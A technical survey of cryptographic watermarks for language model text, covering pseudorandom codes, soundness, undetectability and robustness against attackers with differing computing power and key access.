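# Robust Language Model Watermarks Against Computationally Bounded and Unbounded Attackers

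## How a language model watermark is embedded, detected and attacked

A language model watermark is a hidden statistical signal in text generated by a language model. Anyone who holds the secret detection key can test a passage for the signal, but to everyone else the text should read like ordinary model output. Watermarks are meant to help people recognise machine-written text, for example in plagiarism cases, and several large companies, including OpenAI and Google, have pledged to watermark their models' output. Scott Aaronson in 2022 and John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023 largely started the current line of research. The central difficulty is a conflict between quality and durability. Christ and Gunn (2024) point out in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that preserving quality means changing the text very little, while surviving an editor who wants to remove the watermark seems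 to require changing it a great deal.

### Sampling, and where a signal can hide

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the tokens so far. This computation is deterministic, and the only random step is the next one, in which a sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The two steps repeat until the sampler draws a special end marker.

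The sampler uses random numbers to choose tokens, and the model's provider can replace these with numbers that look random but follow a pattern fixed by a key. Each token then tends to be one that the pattern favours at that position. Anyone with the key can align the text with the pattern and test whether they agree more often than expected by chance.

The simplest version, essentially what Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed, uses one fixed string of random numbers for every response. This watermark is hard to remove by editing, but every response is biased towards the same first word, the same second word and so on. The provider can store many strings and pick one for each response, but the detector then has to compare the text with every stored string, so detection slows as the number of strings grows. Christ and Gunn note that as long as detection stays efficient, an efficient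 observer can still spot the repetition.

How far a token can lean depends on how much choice the model had. The measure of choice is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t),$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit. A 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits, and a token of which the model is certain gives none. For a text that the model has already produced, the matching quantity is the *empirical entropy*, $H_e$: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. If a model answers some question with "Paris" every single time, a watermark that changes nothing noticeable has no room to work, since the watermarked model must answer "Paris" too, and so would a person. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) recounts a proof by Christ, Gunn and Or Zamir that some minimum of entropy is unavoidable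 for any watermark of this kind.

Real text has little entropy in which to embed a watermark. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) takes about one bit per word as realistic. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four open models of one to eight billion parameters and estimated under half a bit per character in long English texts, or a few bits per word. The same texts would presumably be more predictable to larger models, which would narrow the gap between the two figures. The uneven spread of entropy is more awkward for watermarking than the low average. With more context, some fraction of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, which appears as a peak near zero entropy. A text that averages one bit per word therefore probably has many words with almost no entropy and a few with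 several bits.

### Soundness, undetectability and robustness

A watermarking scheme consists of a setup algorithm that draws a secret key $sk$, a generator $\mathsf{Wat}_{sk}$ that answers prompts with watermarked text, and a detector $\mathsf{Detect}_{sk}$ that takes a text and returns true or false. The detector can miss a watermarked text or produce a false positive by flagging an unwatermarked one.

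Precise versions of these requirements use a security parameter $\lambda$, which the designer chooses and which governs the length of the keys and codewords. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of $\lambda$. Cryptographers use this as a stand-in for "feasible". A probability is *negligible*, written $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$, if it shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for every fixed $c$. For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible, and at $\lambda = 100$ it is about $10^{-30}$. But $1/\lambda^3$ is not negligible, and at $\lambda = 100$ it is one in a million, so an attacker who makes a million attempts should expect to succeed about once. Both terms describe what happens as $\lambda$ grows, not at a particular value of $\lambda$, which matters when the text is a few hundred words long.

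Soundness is the guarantee against false positives: the detector almost never flags text that someone produced independently of the key. For every fixed text $t$,

$$\Pr_{sk}\big[\mathsf{Detect}_{sk}(t) = \text{true}\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The probability is over the choice of key, so the text must be fixed before the key is chosen. Someone who has seen the key or watermarked output could write a text that this bound does not cover.

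Undetectability means that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell watermarked output from ordinary output, however many samples it collects. For every polynomial-time algorithm $D$,

$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{\mathsf{Model}} = 1\big] - \Pr\big[D^{\mathsf{Wat}_{sk}} = 1\big]\Big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where the superscript means that $D$ may send prompts of its choice and read the replies. This is stronger than being *distortion-free*, which only asks that a single response follow the original distribution. The fixed-string scheme above is distortion-free and yet easy to detect over several responses. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) counts the early schemes of Aaronson, Kirchenbauer, Zhao and Kuditipudi as detectable in this sense. Whether watermarking needs so strict a standard is debatable, and Christ and Gunn concede as much, since users might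 accept noticeable changes that leave quality high. Their defence is that nobody can measure quality across every use of a model, whereas undetectability rules out a visible loss on any quality measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

Robustness means that the detector still fires after a stated class of changes. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the process that changes the text. Coding theorists call such a process a channel; here it is usually an attacker. Then for watermarked text $t$,

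$$\Pr\big[\mathsf{Detect}_{sk}(\mathcal{E}(t)) = \text{false} \ \text{ and }\ H_e(t) \ge b\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

with a threshold $b$ that depends on the length of the text. If the text had too little entropy to begin with, a miss does not count against the scheme. That condition is easy to skip over, and a good deal hangs on it.

### Counting an attacker's changes

There are two common ways to measure how much an attacker has changed. The *Hamming distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The *edit distance* is the smallest number of single-symbol substitutions, insertions and deletions that turn one string into the other. Take the ten letters of WATERMARKS, delete the T, and add an X at the end to bring the length back to ten:

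| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | A | T | E | R | M | A | R | K | S |
| After | W | A | E | R | M | A | R | K | S | X |
| Same? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The edit distance is 2 and the Hamming distance is 8. One deletion has shifted every later letter, so a detector that compares the strings position by position finds no matches from the third letter on. With bits instead of letters, about half of the shifted positions would still match by chance, but this would not help the detector, because unrelated bit strings also match in about half their positions.

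For text, protection against substitutions is therefore much weaker than protection against edits, because anyone can delete a word. This matters less for images. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth et al., 2024) points to an image watermark embedded in an internal representation of fixed size, so changing the picture alters entries of that representation without inserting or removing any.

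### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message, so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. The redundant string is a codeword. Ordinary codewords are full of visible structure, and a watermark built from them would show. In 2024 Christ and Gunn introduced the *pseudorandom code*, or PRC, whose codewords look uniformly random to any efficient observer without the key. It has algorithms for drawing a key, encoding and decoding, and it must satisfy these conditions:

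- Robustness: if $x$ is a codeword for message $m$ and $\mathcal{E}$ is a channel from the stated class, decoding $\mathcal{E}(x)$ returns $m$, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: any fixed string decodes to "nothing found", except with negligible probability over the key.
- Pseudorandomness: no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish a supply of codewords from a supply of fresh random strings.

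A watermark needs to carry only one message, "marked", and a code with a single possible message is a *zero-bit* code.

A simple construction illustrates the conflict between robustness and pseudorandomness. It draws the first $\ell$ bits of the codeword at random, then computes each later bit by applying a keyed function to the $\ell$ bits before it. The function's outputs look random without the key. The decoder recomputes these relations and counts how many hold, which is about half in an unrelated string and all in an undamaged codeword. Christ and Gunn observe that earlier hash-based watermarks, including Aaronson's and Kirchenbauer's, essentially use this construction.

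Choosing $\ell$ is difficult. A relation is sure to survive only if none of its $\ell + 1$ bits has changed. With $\ell = 128$ and one bit in ten flipped at random, roughly one relation in 800,000 survives intact, which is too few to detect. A short $\ell$ would preserve the signal, but opening strings would start to repeat after roughly $2^{\ell/2}$ codewords, or about a thousand at $\ell = 20$, and codewords with the same opening have the same continuation. Christ and Gunn instead used secret parity checks that each involve only a few bits, in order to tolerate a constant fraction of errors.

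Alrabiah and colleagues give a short argument that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust yields a pseudorandom code (PRC). When the watermarked model is asked for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", undetectability makes its answers look like fresh coin flips, robustness lets the detector recognise them after damage, and soundness makes the detector reject unrelated sequences. The model with that prompt is therefore the encoder of a zero-bit PRC.

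### From code to watermark

The route in the other direction is the one that schemes use. Assume for now that the model writes in bits, and let $p$ be the probability that it gives to the next bit being 1. Let $x$ be the next bit of a codeword. Instead of drawing the next bit of text from $\mathrm{Ber}(p)$, the distribution that gives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, Christ and Gunn draw it from

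$$\mathrm{Ber}\big(p - (-1)^x \cdot \min(p,\, 1-p)\big).$$

This raises the probability of a 1 by $\min(p, 1-p)$ when $x = 1$ and lowers it by the same amount when $x = 0$. It is the largest shift that keeps both resulting probabilities between 0 and 1.

At $p = 0.5$, the probability of a 1 becomes 0 for $x = 0$ and 1 for $x = 1$, so the text copies the codeword. Averaged over a random $x$, the probability is $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, the same as the model's. At $p = 0.9$, the shift is only 0.1, which gives 0.8 for $x = 0$ and 1.0 for $x = 1$, and the average is again the model's 0.9. The last column below shows what the key holder gains.

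| $p$ | Entropy (bits) | Chance of a 1 if $x=0$ | Chance of a 1 if $x=1$ | Average | Chance that the text bit equals $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 | 51% |

Undetectability follows almost directly from the averaging. If the bits $x$ are truly random, each bit of text follows the model's own distribution exactly, and so does the whole response. The watermark replaces these random bits with PRC codewords. An efficient algorithm that could tell the watermarked model from the original could also be used to tell codewords from random strings, by running it on text generated from those strings with the sampling rule. Because the codewords are pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm can do that.

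To detect the watermark, the key holder treats the text as a damaged codeword and runs the decoder on it. An excerpt may begin in the middle of a codeword, and deletions may have shortened it, so the detector tries every plausible window. A long response contains many codewords in a row, and in the full scheme the generator combines each with its own secret random string before embedding it. Christ and Gunn omitted this step in an earlier version of their paper and found that the robustness proof failed without it, because the errors in one block can depend on the codewords embedded in the blocks before it.

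Real models generate tokens, so each token needs a binary label before a bitwise watermark can be applied. OLMo 2 1B, one of the models that Scheibner and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so fixed-length labels take 17 bits each. The model's token probabilities determine the probabilities for each successive bit of the label, and the sampling rule applies to those. This preserves the total entropy but spreads it over 17 positions. Giving common tokens shorter labels reduces the average number of positions. Another option is to embed the watermark only in the first bit of each label, though Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, object that this bit has much entropy only if the designer can guess the model's typical distribution in advance.

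### Errors that come before the attacker

The 60% in the table means that at $p = 0.9$ four bits in ten disagree with the codeword before anyone edits the text. Christ and Gunn treat the sampling step itself as a noisy channel, which they call the *embedding channel*, and bound its noise. If a stretch of text has more than $c$ bits of empirical entropy per binary position, then at most a share $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{c^2}{16}$ of its bits differ from the codeword, except with negligible probability. Any positive $c$ keeps this share below one half, the value at which the text would look unrelated to the codeword.

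For a token with one bit of entropy and a 17-bit label, in the best case one bit is a fair coin flip and the other 16 are forced. The fair bit copies the codeword and the forced bits match it half the time, so 47% of the bits are wrong on average. The bound, with $c = 1/17$, guarantees only that fewer than 49.98% are wrong. A decoder can work at such error rates if the text is long enough, but these errors use up most of what the code can tolerate.

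An attacker's changes add to the errors from embedding. If 40% of the bits are wrong after embedding, flipping a random tenth of all the bits raises the total to 42%, because some flips correct earlier errors. According to Alrabiah and colleagues, detection requires the combination of embedding noise and attack to stay within what the code can correct.

Attackers can also make the embedding worse through the prompt. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. Each emoji is a token with no entropy, and deleting them joins words that were not adjacent in the model's output, which defeats any detector that relies on unbroken runs of text. Designers can patch hash-based schemes against regularly spaced emojis, but Christ and Gunn know of no patch for randomly placed ones. They propose a PRC that survives random deletions. However,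 the proof for watermarks assumes that embedding errors are independent and equally likely at every position. Mazor and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic because it needs uncorrelated tokens of consistently high entropy, and natural language is close to the opposite. The near-zero peak that Scheibner and colleagues measured supports their objection.

Some limits on robustness apply to every scheme. Mazor and colleagues consider a model that writes $2L$ tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, so that every token carries exactly one bit. By changing at most $L$ tokens, half of the text, an attacker can reach at least half of all possible sequences. If the detector flags all of them, it also flags at least half of all purely random sequences, which violates soundness. Otherwise, the attacker can change the text into a sequence that the detector misses.

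Every robustness guarantee for these schemes holds only within an *edit budget*, the largest share of symbols that the attacker may substitute, insert or delete. An attacker who has another program rewrite the whole text exceeds this budget, so the guarantees don't apply. Within the budget, the damage depends heavily on how the attacker picks the symbols. In the example with 40% embedding errors, flipping a tenth of the bits at random raised the error rate to 42%, and the watermark was still detectable in a long enough text. An attacker who knew the codeword could flip the same number of bits but choose only correct ones. This would raise the error rate to 50%, and the text would then match the codeword no better than a random string would.

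## Computing power and knowledge of the key as two separate limits on an attacker

The attacker who pushed the error rate from 40% to 50% needed almost no computing power, since the attack only compares two strings and flips bits that agree. The whole advantage came from knowing the codeword. "Bounded" and "unbounded" describe only how much an attacker can compute, not what the attacker knows or is trying to do.

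### Recognising a watermark and removing it

Undetectability concerns whether an observer can recognise watermarked output. The observer edits nothing, so the edit budget doesn't matter. Robustness concerns whether an attacker can defeat the detector within that budget, usually already knowing that the text is watermarked. For example, a student who takes an essay from a chatbot whose provider has announced a watermark knows that the essay is watermarked, but is no closer to removing the watermark.

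Christ and colleagues limit the distinguisher and the error channel differently. The distinguisher must run in polynomial time and does not have the secret key. The error channel receives the key and has unlimited computing time, but can introduce only a limited number of errors. Christ and colleagues point out that such a channel can tell codewords from random strings, and that this need not harm robustness. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves a limit on how much tampering a scheme can survive, using codes that have a key, an encoder and a decoder but need not produce codewords that look random. Requiring codewords to look random makes a watermark harder to detect but does not change the limit.

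### Why an observer with unlimited computing can always see the watermark

Suppose that the key has $s$ bits, that each codeword has $n$ bits, and that the encoder uses $r$ fresh random bits per codeword, with $r$ smaller than $n$. One key then produces at most $2^{rT}$ different sequences of $T$ codewords, and all the keys together produce at most $2^{s+rT}$. Truly random strings can form any of $2^{nT}$ sequences. The share of sequences that the encoder can reach is therefore at most

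$$\frac{2^{s+rT}}{2^{nT}} = 2^{\,s-(n-r)T}.$$

Every codeword adds $n-r$ bits to the shortfall, while the key's $s$ bits count only once. Here is the calculation for a toy code with $n = 10$, $r = 6$ and a 20-bit key:

| Codewords seen | Bits in the samples | Bits that determine them | Largest share of sequences the encoder can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 + 6 = 26 | no limit |
| 5 | 50 | 20 + 30 = 50 | no limit |
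| 6 | 60 | 20 + 36 = 56 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 + 48 = 68 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 + 60 = 80 | about 1 in a million |

An observer with unlimited computing power tries every key with every choice of random bits, and answers "watermarked" if some combination reproduces all the samples. This answer is always right on real codewords, and wrong about once in a million times on ten random strings. The largest advantage that any observer can have, however powerful, is called the *statistical distance*. Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2025) note in *New Constructions of Pseudorandom Codes* that the distance between a uniform choice from a set $A$ and a uniform choice from a subset $B$ is $1 - |B|/|A|$. When sequences of codewords make up only a millionth of all sequences, the distance is almost 1.

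Soundness keeps $r$ below $n$, so a designer cannot prevent the attack by making them equal. A detector that almost never flags unrelated strings accepts only a small share $\delta$ of all $n$-bit strings under a typical key, and that key's codewords must be among them. This version of the argument also covers encoders that add random noise and so could output any string. The observer runs the detector under every key, except the rare keys that accept too many strings, and checks whether any one key accepts all the samples. For random strings, the chance of this is at most about $2^s\delta^T$. With a 128-bit key and a false positive rate of one in a million, or roughly $2^{-20}$, seven samples reduce this chance to about $2^{-12}$, or 1 in 4,096. The same search works on texts instead of codewords if they have enough entropy for the detector to flag them.

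A handful of samples thus contains enough information to recognise the watermark, which stays hidden only because searching for the key takes so much computation. A machine that tested $10^{18}$ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try all $2^{128}$. No one has proved that a faster algorithm is impossible, so undetectability over many samples depends on the assumption that none exists. Christ and colleagues say this about their own code, which is the one designed to survive attackers with unlimited computing power.

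Their code also shows how soon the assumption becomes necessary. Its secret key is a random reordering of the positions and a random relabelling of the symbols at each position. Every codeword is scrambled with the same key and then receives fresh random errors. For 1,024 bits, the reordering takes about 8,770 bits to write down and the relabelling another 1,024, about 9,800 in total. If a codeword carries a 32-bit message and the noise flips a tenth of the bits at random, the message and the noise together contain about 512 bits of fresh randomness, which is 512 bits short of the codeword's length. By the twentieth codeword, the total shortfall is larger than the key. In general, the key grows in proportion to $n \log n$ and the shortfall per codeword in proportion to $n$, so an observer with unlimited computing power needs on the order of $\log n$ codewords.

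With fewer codewords than that, there may be nothing to find. Christ and colleagues prove, without any computational assumption, that for an alphabet of constant size, a small multiple of $\log n$ codewords are jointly almost exactly uniform. The proof uses the fact that the random reordering destroys all information about position. With three binary codewords, for example, each position shows one of the eight patterns 000 to 111, and only the counts of each pattern matter. A very simple program can compute these counts in one pass, and the added noise, together with the near-independence of small groups of codeword symbols, makes them look the same as for random strings. The number of patterns doubles with each extra codeword, and by about $\log n$ codewords there are too many for the argument to work. The theorem does not cover the larger alphabets that their construction for edits uses.

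A scheme "robust to unbounded attackers" still relies on a computational assumption to hide its codewords, but not to correct errors. Suppose a detector accepts every string within 20% of a codeword, and an attacker may change 10% of the positions. The attacker's string then differs from the codeword in at most 10% of positions, so the detector accepts it, whether the attacker guessed blindly or found the key and can list every codeword. The code of Christ and colleagues relies on the permuted codes conjecture. If somebody refuted that conjecture, the codewords would become recognisable, but the code would correct as many errors as before.

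### A grid of attackers

Robustness results differ in how much the attacker can compute and what information the attacker has. An attacker may have one watermarked output or many. Some codes have a separate *encoding key*, which lets anyone who has it produce codewords but not test for them, and the attacker may have this key. Another attacker may be able to submit texts to the detector and see its answers. The most informed attacker has the detection key and can compute those answers directly. The table shows which codes are robust to a constant fraction of errors against each attacker.

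| What the attacker has | Polynomial time | Unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Christ and Gunn's code holds | Holds with a secret shift and reordering |
| Many outputs | Holds, as Alrabiah and colleagues proved | The same argument applies |
| The encoding key | Holds, by the same proof | The same argument applies |
| The detector's answers | A strengthened code by Alrabiah and colleagues holds | The strengthened code's proof no longer applies |
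| The detection key | Christ and Gunn's code fails; that of Christ and colleagues holds | The code of Christ and colleagues holds |

A guarantee against an attacker with unlimited computing power and the detection key also holds against weaker attackers, so the guarantee for the code in the bottom right cell applies to every cell in the grid.

Most of the early codes belong in the top row. Christ and Gunn proved their 2024 code robust to an oblivious attacker, whose changes depend neither on the keys nor on other outputs. The codes that Ghentiyala and Guruswami build from other hardness assumptions have the same kind of guarantee, as does Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra's 2024 code for insertions and deletions. Unlimited computing power helps this attacker surprisingly little. Ghentiyala and Guruswami describe a technique that adds two things to the secret key: a random string, which the encoder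 adds to every codeword, and a random reordering of the positions. To an attacker who sees only one output, the shifted codeword is a uniformly random string with no information about the reordering, so whichever positions the attacker flips, the flips land in random places of the original codeword. A second output weakens this protection, because adding two codewords bit by bit cancels the shift.

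The gap between one output and many can be much larger than that. Alrabiah and colleagues recount an example by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, in which any watermarked model is altered to reply without a watermark whenever the prompt contains one. An oblivious attacker gains nothing from this change, since finding a watermarked prompt requires a watermarked output. But an attacker with two queries can ask for a text, send it back as the next prompt and receive an unwatermarked reply without making any edits. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach had shown that one early watermark was robust to attackers with many outputs, but only at an error rate that shrinks as the security parameter grows. They conjectured that Christ and Gunn's code would do better.

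Alrabiah and colleagues confirmed the conjecture for a slightly modified version, which puts that code in the rows for many outputs and for the encoding key. They define the attacker as efficient, but they call the result unconditional, and their argument lets the errors depend on the encoding key in any way. For an attacker who can also query the detector, they transform the code so that each codeword takes its randomness from a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed function whose outputs look random to efficient observers. An attacker with unlimited computing power could tell those outputs from random ones, so the proof covers only polynomial-time attackers. In the version with a public encoding key, the proof treats a hash function as truly random.

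An attacker who holds the detection key can defeat Christ and Gunn's code with an ordinary computer. The key is a list of parity checks, each a few positions whose bits should add up to an even number, and the detector counts how many checks fail. With the list, the attacker can solve a system of linear equations to find bit flips that break the checks, and Alrabiah and colleagues note that flipping a vanishing share of the positions is enough. The altered string is still very close to the codeword, but this detector does not measure closeness directly. The code of Christ and colleagues avoids the weakness by undoing the scrambling and running an ordinary error-correcting decoder, which tolerates any pattern of errors up to its limit. Some watermarks that give up undetectability also belong in the bottom row, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, whose edit bound does not depend on what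 the attacker knows.

### When unlimited computing amounts to holding the key

An attacker with unlimited time can try every key. Whether this is as good as having the key depends on how many keys are consistent with what the attacker has seen.

For hash-based schemes, usually only one key is consistent with a long enough watermarked text. Suppose the keyed function has a 128-bit key. A wrong key predicts each bit correctly half the time, so it matches 168 undamaged bits with probability $2^{-168}$. The expected number of wrong keys that match is $2^{128-168}$, or about one in a trillion. With embedding errors, the attacker needs more text, but the conclusion is the same. An attacker with unlimited computing power can therefore find the key by trying every possibility, and can then do anything that an attacker who already knew the key could do.

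Christ and Gunn's code can behave differently, since the watermarked outputs do not determine which parity checks the detector uses. Even an attacker who has the encoding key, and therefore knows the entire set of noise-free codewords, can only list the checks that all of these codewords satisfy. If the code has dimension $d$, meaning that $d$ random bits select a codeword, then a given check holds for all codewords by accident with probability about $2^{-d}$. The number of accidental checks on $t$ positions is therefore about

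$$\binom{n}{t}\cdot 2^{-d}.$$

Take $n = 2^{20}$, about a million positions, with $t = 20$ and $d = 200$. There are about $2^{339}$ ways to choose 20 positions, and about $2^{139}$ of the resulting checks hold. The detection key might consist of a thousand of them. Alrabiah and colleagues show that, given the encoding key, the secret checks are effectively a random draw from this list, so an attacker who lists every check can easily recognise the codewords but cannot tell which checks are in the detection key. They also prove, as the next section explains, that any error within the budget leaves well over half of the list satisfied.

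The detector's answers could slowly reveal the key. The key is a thousand checks chosen from $2^{139}$, which takes about 130,000 bits to specify. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least about 130,000 answers to identify the key exactly. But an attacker might be able to do damage with much less than the exact key.

Short checks remove this ambiguity. When $t = 3$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, there are only about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ possible checks, and the expected number that hold by accident is around $10^{-19}$. Every check that holds therefore almost certainly belongs to the key, and finding them does not take unlimited computing. Christ and colleagues describe this problem in an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song, whose most robust setting uses checks on three positions. An attacker can test all $n^3$ candidates, roughly a trillion at this length,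 and keep those that correlate with watermarked images. Designers choose short checks because they survive more errors, but at such settings a determined attacker can move from the row for many outputs to the row for the detection key.

### Observers with limited memory

Ghentiyala and Guruswami limit the observer's memory as well as its running time, which lets them prove pseudorandomness without any conjecture. The observer reads a stream once and must store anything it may need later. Their code has codewords and a key of length proportional to $n$, and no polynomial-time observer with memory of order $n^{1.5-\varepsilon}$, for any small constant $\varepsilon > 0$, can tell a stream of codewords from a stream of random bits.

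Each codeword begins with $n$ random bits, followed by check bits. The encoder computes each check bit by adding up, modulo 2, a secret set of about $\log n$ of the random bits, then flips the result with probability $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ for some small $\gamma$. The key holder recomputes the checks and tests whether noticeably more than half of them agree. The detector also rejects any string whose first $n$ bits have too unequal a number of zeros and ones. Without this rule, the all-zero string would pass every check under every key, which would violate soundness.

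The security proof builds on Ran Raz's theorem that learning a secret parity from random examples takes either memory of order $n^2$ or more than polynomially many examples. Later work extended such bounds to secrets that involve few positions and to noisy examples, and for this code the memory bound is roughly $n/\gamma$. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore forces the observer to use more memory, but the key holder then needs about $1/\gamma^2$ check bits to detect the signal. In the longer version of their paper, Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024) set $\gamma$ close to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The check bits then take up no more room than the random bits, and the memory bound is about $n^{1.5}$.

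The counting argument still applies to this code and helps explain why memory is the obstacle. A check that holds with probability $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ reveals only about $2.9\gamma^2$ bits of information. Ignoring small powers of $n$, all the checks in a codeword together reveal a dozen bits or so, while the key has on the order of $n$ bits. The observer therefore needs on the order of $n$ codewords to determine the key. Each codeword is about $n$ bits long, so this is roughly $n^2$ bits in total, but memory of $n^{1.5}$ bits holds only about $\sqrt{n}$ codewords. The limit on time also matters, because without it an observer could test one candidate check at a time against fresh codewords, using very little memory.

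The best secret-key encryption of this type, in which the communicating parties have to store the whole message, is secure against observers with memory of order $n^2$. Ghentiyala and Guruswami come fairly close to that while also correcting errors. Their proof covers only errors that flip each bit independently with any constant probability below one half. They expect that a secret shift and reordering would extend it to errors that an attacker chooses, but this would require a key of order $n \log n$ bits. A longer key is a real drawback when the honest users may have little memory themselves.

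The code is unlikely to be useful for watermarking text. At $n = 10{,}000$ and ignoring constants, the memory limit of $n^{1.5}$ is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, far less than any phone has. A language model also needs far more than that, and its memory counts towards the limit because the proof of undetectability involves running the model. Ghentiyala and Guruswami suggest that security against memory of order $n^5$ might be enough in practice. For the same codeword length, that would be $10^{20}$ bits, or more than ten exabytes.

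## Robustness against attackers who lack the detection key

Unless the observer's memory is limited, a pseudorandom code has to rely on a problem that people believe is hard. Christ and Gunn based their code on a problem about error-correcting codes, and the main results on attackers who lack the key are about that code.

### A code with secret checks

Let $G$ be a table of random bits with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is much smaller than $n$. A $d$-bit string $u$ selects some of the columns, and adding them bit by bit modulo 2 (the operation $\oplus$) gives the $n$-bit string $Gu$. The $2^d$ possible sums form a random linear code $\mathcal{C}$, in which the sum of two codewords is again a codeword. Flipping a small share $\eta$ of a codeword's bits at random gives a noisy codeword. *Learning parity with noise*, or LPN, is the problem of distinguishing noisy codewords from random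 strings. The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can do this, even when given $G$.

That assumption is too strong to be useful on its own. If noisy codewords look random to everyone who has $G$, the provider cannot recognise them either. Christ and Gunn therefore build $G$ around a secret shortcut:

1. Draw $r$ secret checks, each a random choice of $t$ of the $n$ positions. Write them as the rows of a matrix $H$, with a 1 at each chosen position. This is the detection key.
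2. Draw $G$ at random from the matrices with $HG = 0$, in which every column has an even number of 1s among the positions of every check. Sums of such columns have the same property, so every codeword passes every check.
3. Draw a random $n$-bit shift $z$. Together, $G$ and $z$ form the encoding key.
4. To encode, draw $u$ and a noise pattern $e^*$, and output $Gu \oplus z \oplus e^*$.
5. To test a string $x$, remove the shift, compute $H(x \oplus z)$ and count the 1s, each of which is a failed check. Report a watermark if fewer than $(\tfrac12 - r^{-1/4})\,r$ checks fail.

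With 10,000 checks, the threshold is 4,000 failures. An unrelated string fails about 5,000 of them, and the probability that it fails fewer than 4,000 is below $e^{-200}$. Because of the random shift, this holds for every fixed string, including the all-zero string.

After some bits have flipped, a check still holds if an even number of the flips fall on its positions. If each bit is wrong with probability $p$, this happens with probability

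$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1-2p)^t.$$

The *bias* of the errors is $1-2p$, which is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when half the bits are wrong. The bias of a check on $t$ positions is the chance that it holds minus the chance that it fails, which equals $(1-2p)^t$. At $p = 0.1$, a check on 4 positions holds about 70% of the time, and a check on 20 positions holds 50.6% of the time.

Longer checks therefore weaken the signal, but shorter ones are easier to find. If the check length $t$ is fixed, an attacker can list all $\binom{n}{t}$ possible checks in polynomial time and test each against a supply of codewords. But the signal has to exceed about $r^{-1/4}$, and $r$ is at most $n$, so $t$ can grow no faster than $\log n$. Christ and Gunn use the fastest growth allowed, $t = \Theta(\log n)$. Listing every candidate then takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is more than any polynomial but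 far less than the exponential time cryptographers usually hope for. Alrabiah and colleagues remark that every pseudorandom code known in late 2024 had an attack of this kind.

Ordinary error-correcting codes use sparse checks to locate and repair errors, but the standard method tolerates noise only up to about $(\log t)/t$. This limit shrinks as $t$ grows, so with $t$ proportional to $\log n$ the method fails at any constant error rate. The detector therefore only counts failed checks, and the code carries only the message "marked".

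### Two sets of assumptions

LPN concerns a random $G$, but the provider built this $G$ to satisfy $H$, so the security proof has to show that nobody notices the difference. Christ and Gunn do this in two ways, which differ in the number of columns $d$.

In the first, $d$ is proportional to $\log^2 n$. A random table with so few columns satisfies a very large number of sparse checks by chance, so planting up to $0.99n$ more barely changes its distribution. Christ and Gunn prove that $G$ is then almost exactly uniform, with no assumption about computing power. The only remaining assumption is LPN, but in a stronger form than usual, because the secret $u$ has only about $\log^2 n$ bits. An attacker who runs for $n^c = 2^{c\log n}$ steps runs for about $2^{c\sqrt{d}}$ steps in terms of the secret's length. LPN must resist attacks of that length, whereas ordinary LPN only has to resist polynomial-time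 attacks. The stronger assumption is usually called $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$-hardness, where $n$ is the length of the secret.

In the second case, $d = n^{\varepsilon}$ for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The secret is now long enough for ordinary LPN, but a random table with this many columns satisfies no sparse checks, so a long enough search would reveal the planted ones. The proof therefore also needs the *planted XOR* assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell a random linear space from one with a single planted sparse check.

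Hiding one check is enough to hide many. Suppose an algorithm could tell a space with $r$ planted checks from a space with none. Then, for some $i$ between 0 and $r-1$, it can tell $i$ checks from $i+1$ with at least $1/r$ of its total advantage. Given a space that may contain one planted check, an attacker can plant $i$ more by keeping only the vectors that satisfy them, and then run the algorithm. The attacker can use the output to detect the original check, which contradicts the assumption that a single check is hidden.

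The planted XOR assumption has had much less scrutiny than LPN. The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper assumed it with $d$ proportional to $n$, but an anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published theorem shows it is false in that case. They lowered $d$, and none of their results changed much. The construction that needs only LPN was never affected, which is one reason to prefer it. The stronger results that follow are another.

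### Errors chosen without seeing other outputs

The 2024 guarantee covers any process that changes at most a fraction $p$ of the bits, for any constant $p$ below one half. The changes can depend on the codeword in any way, but they must be chosen without access to the keys or other codewords.

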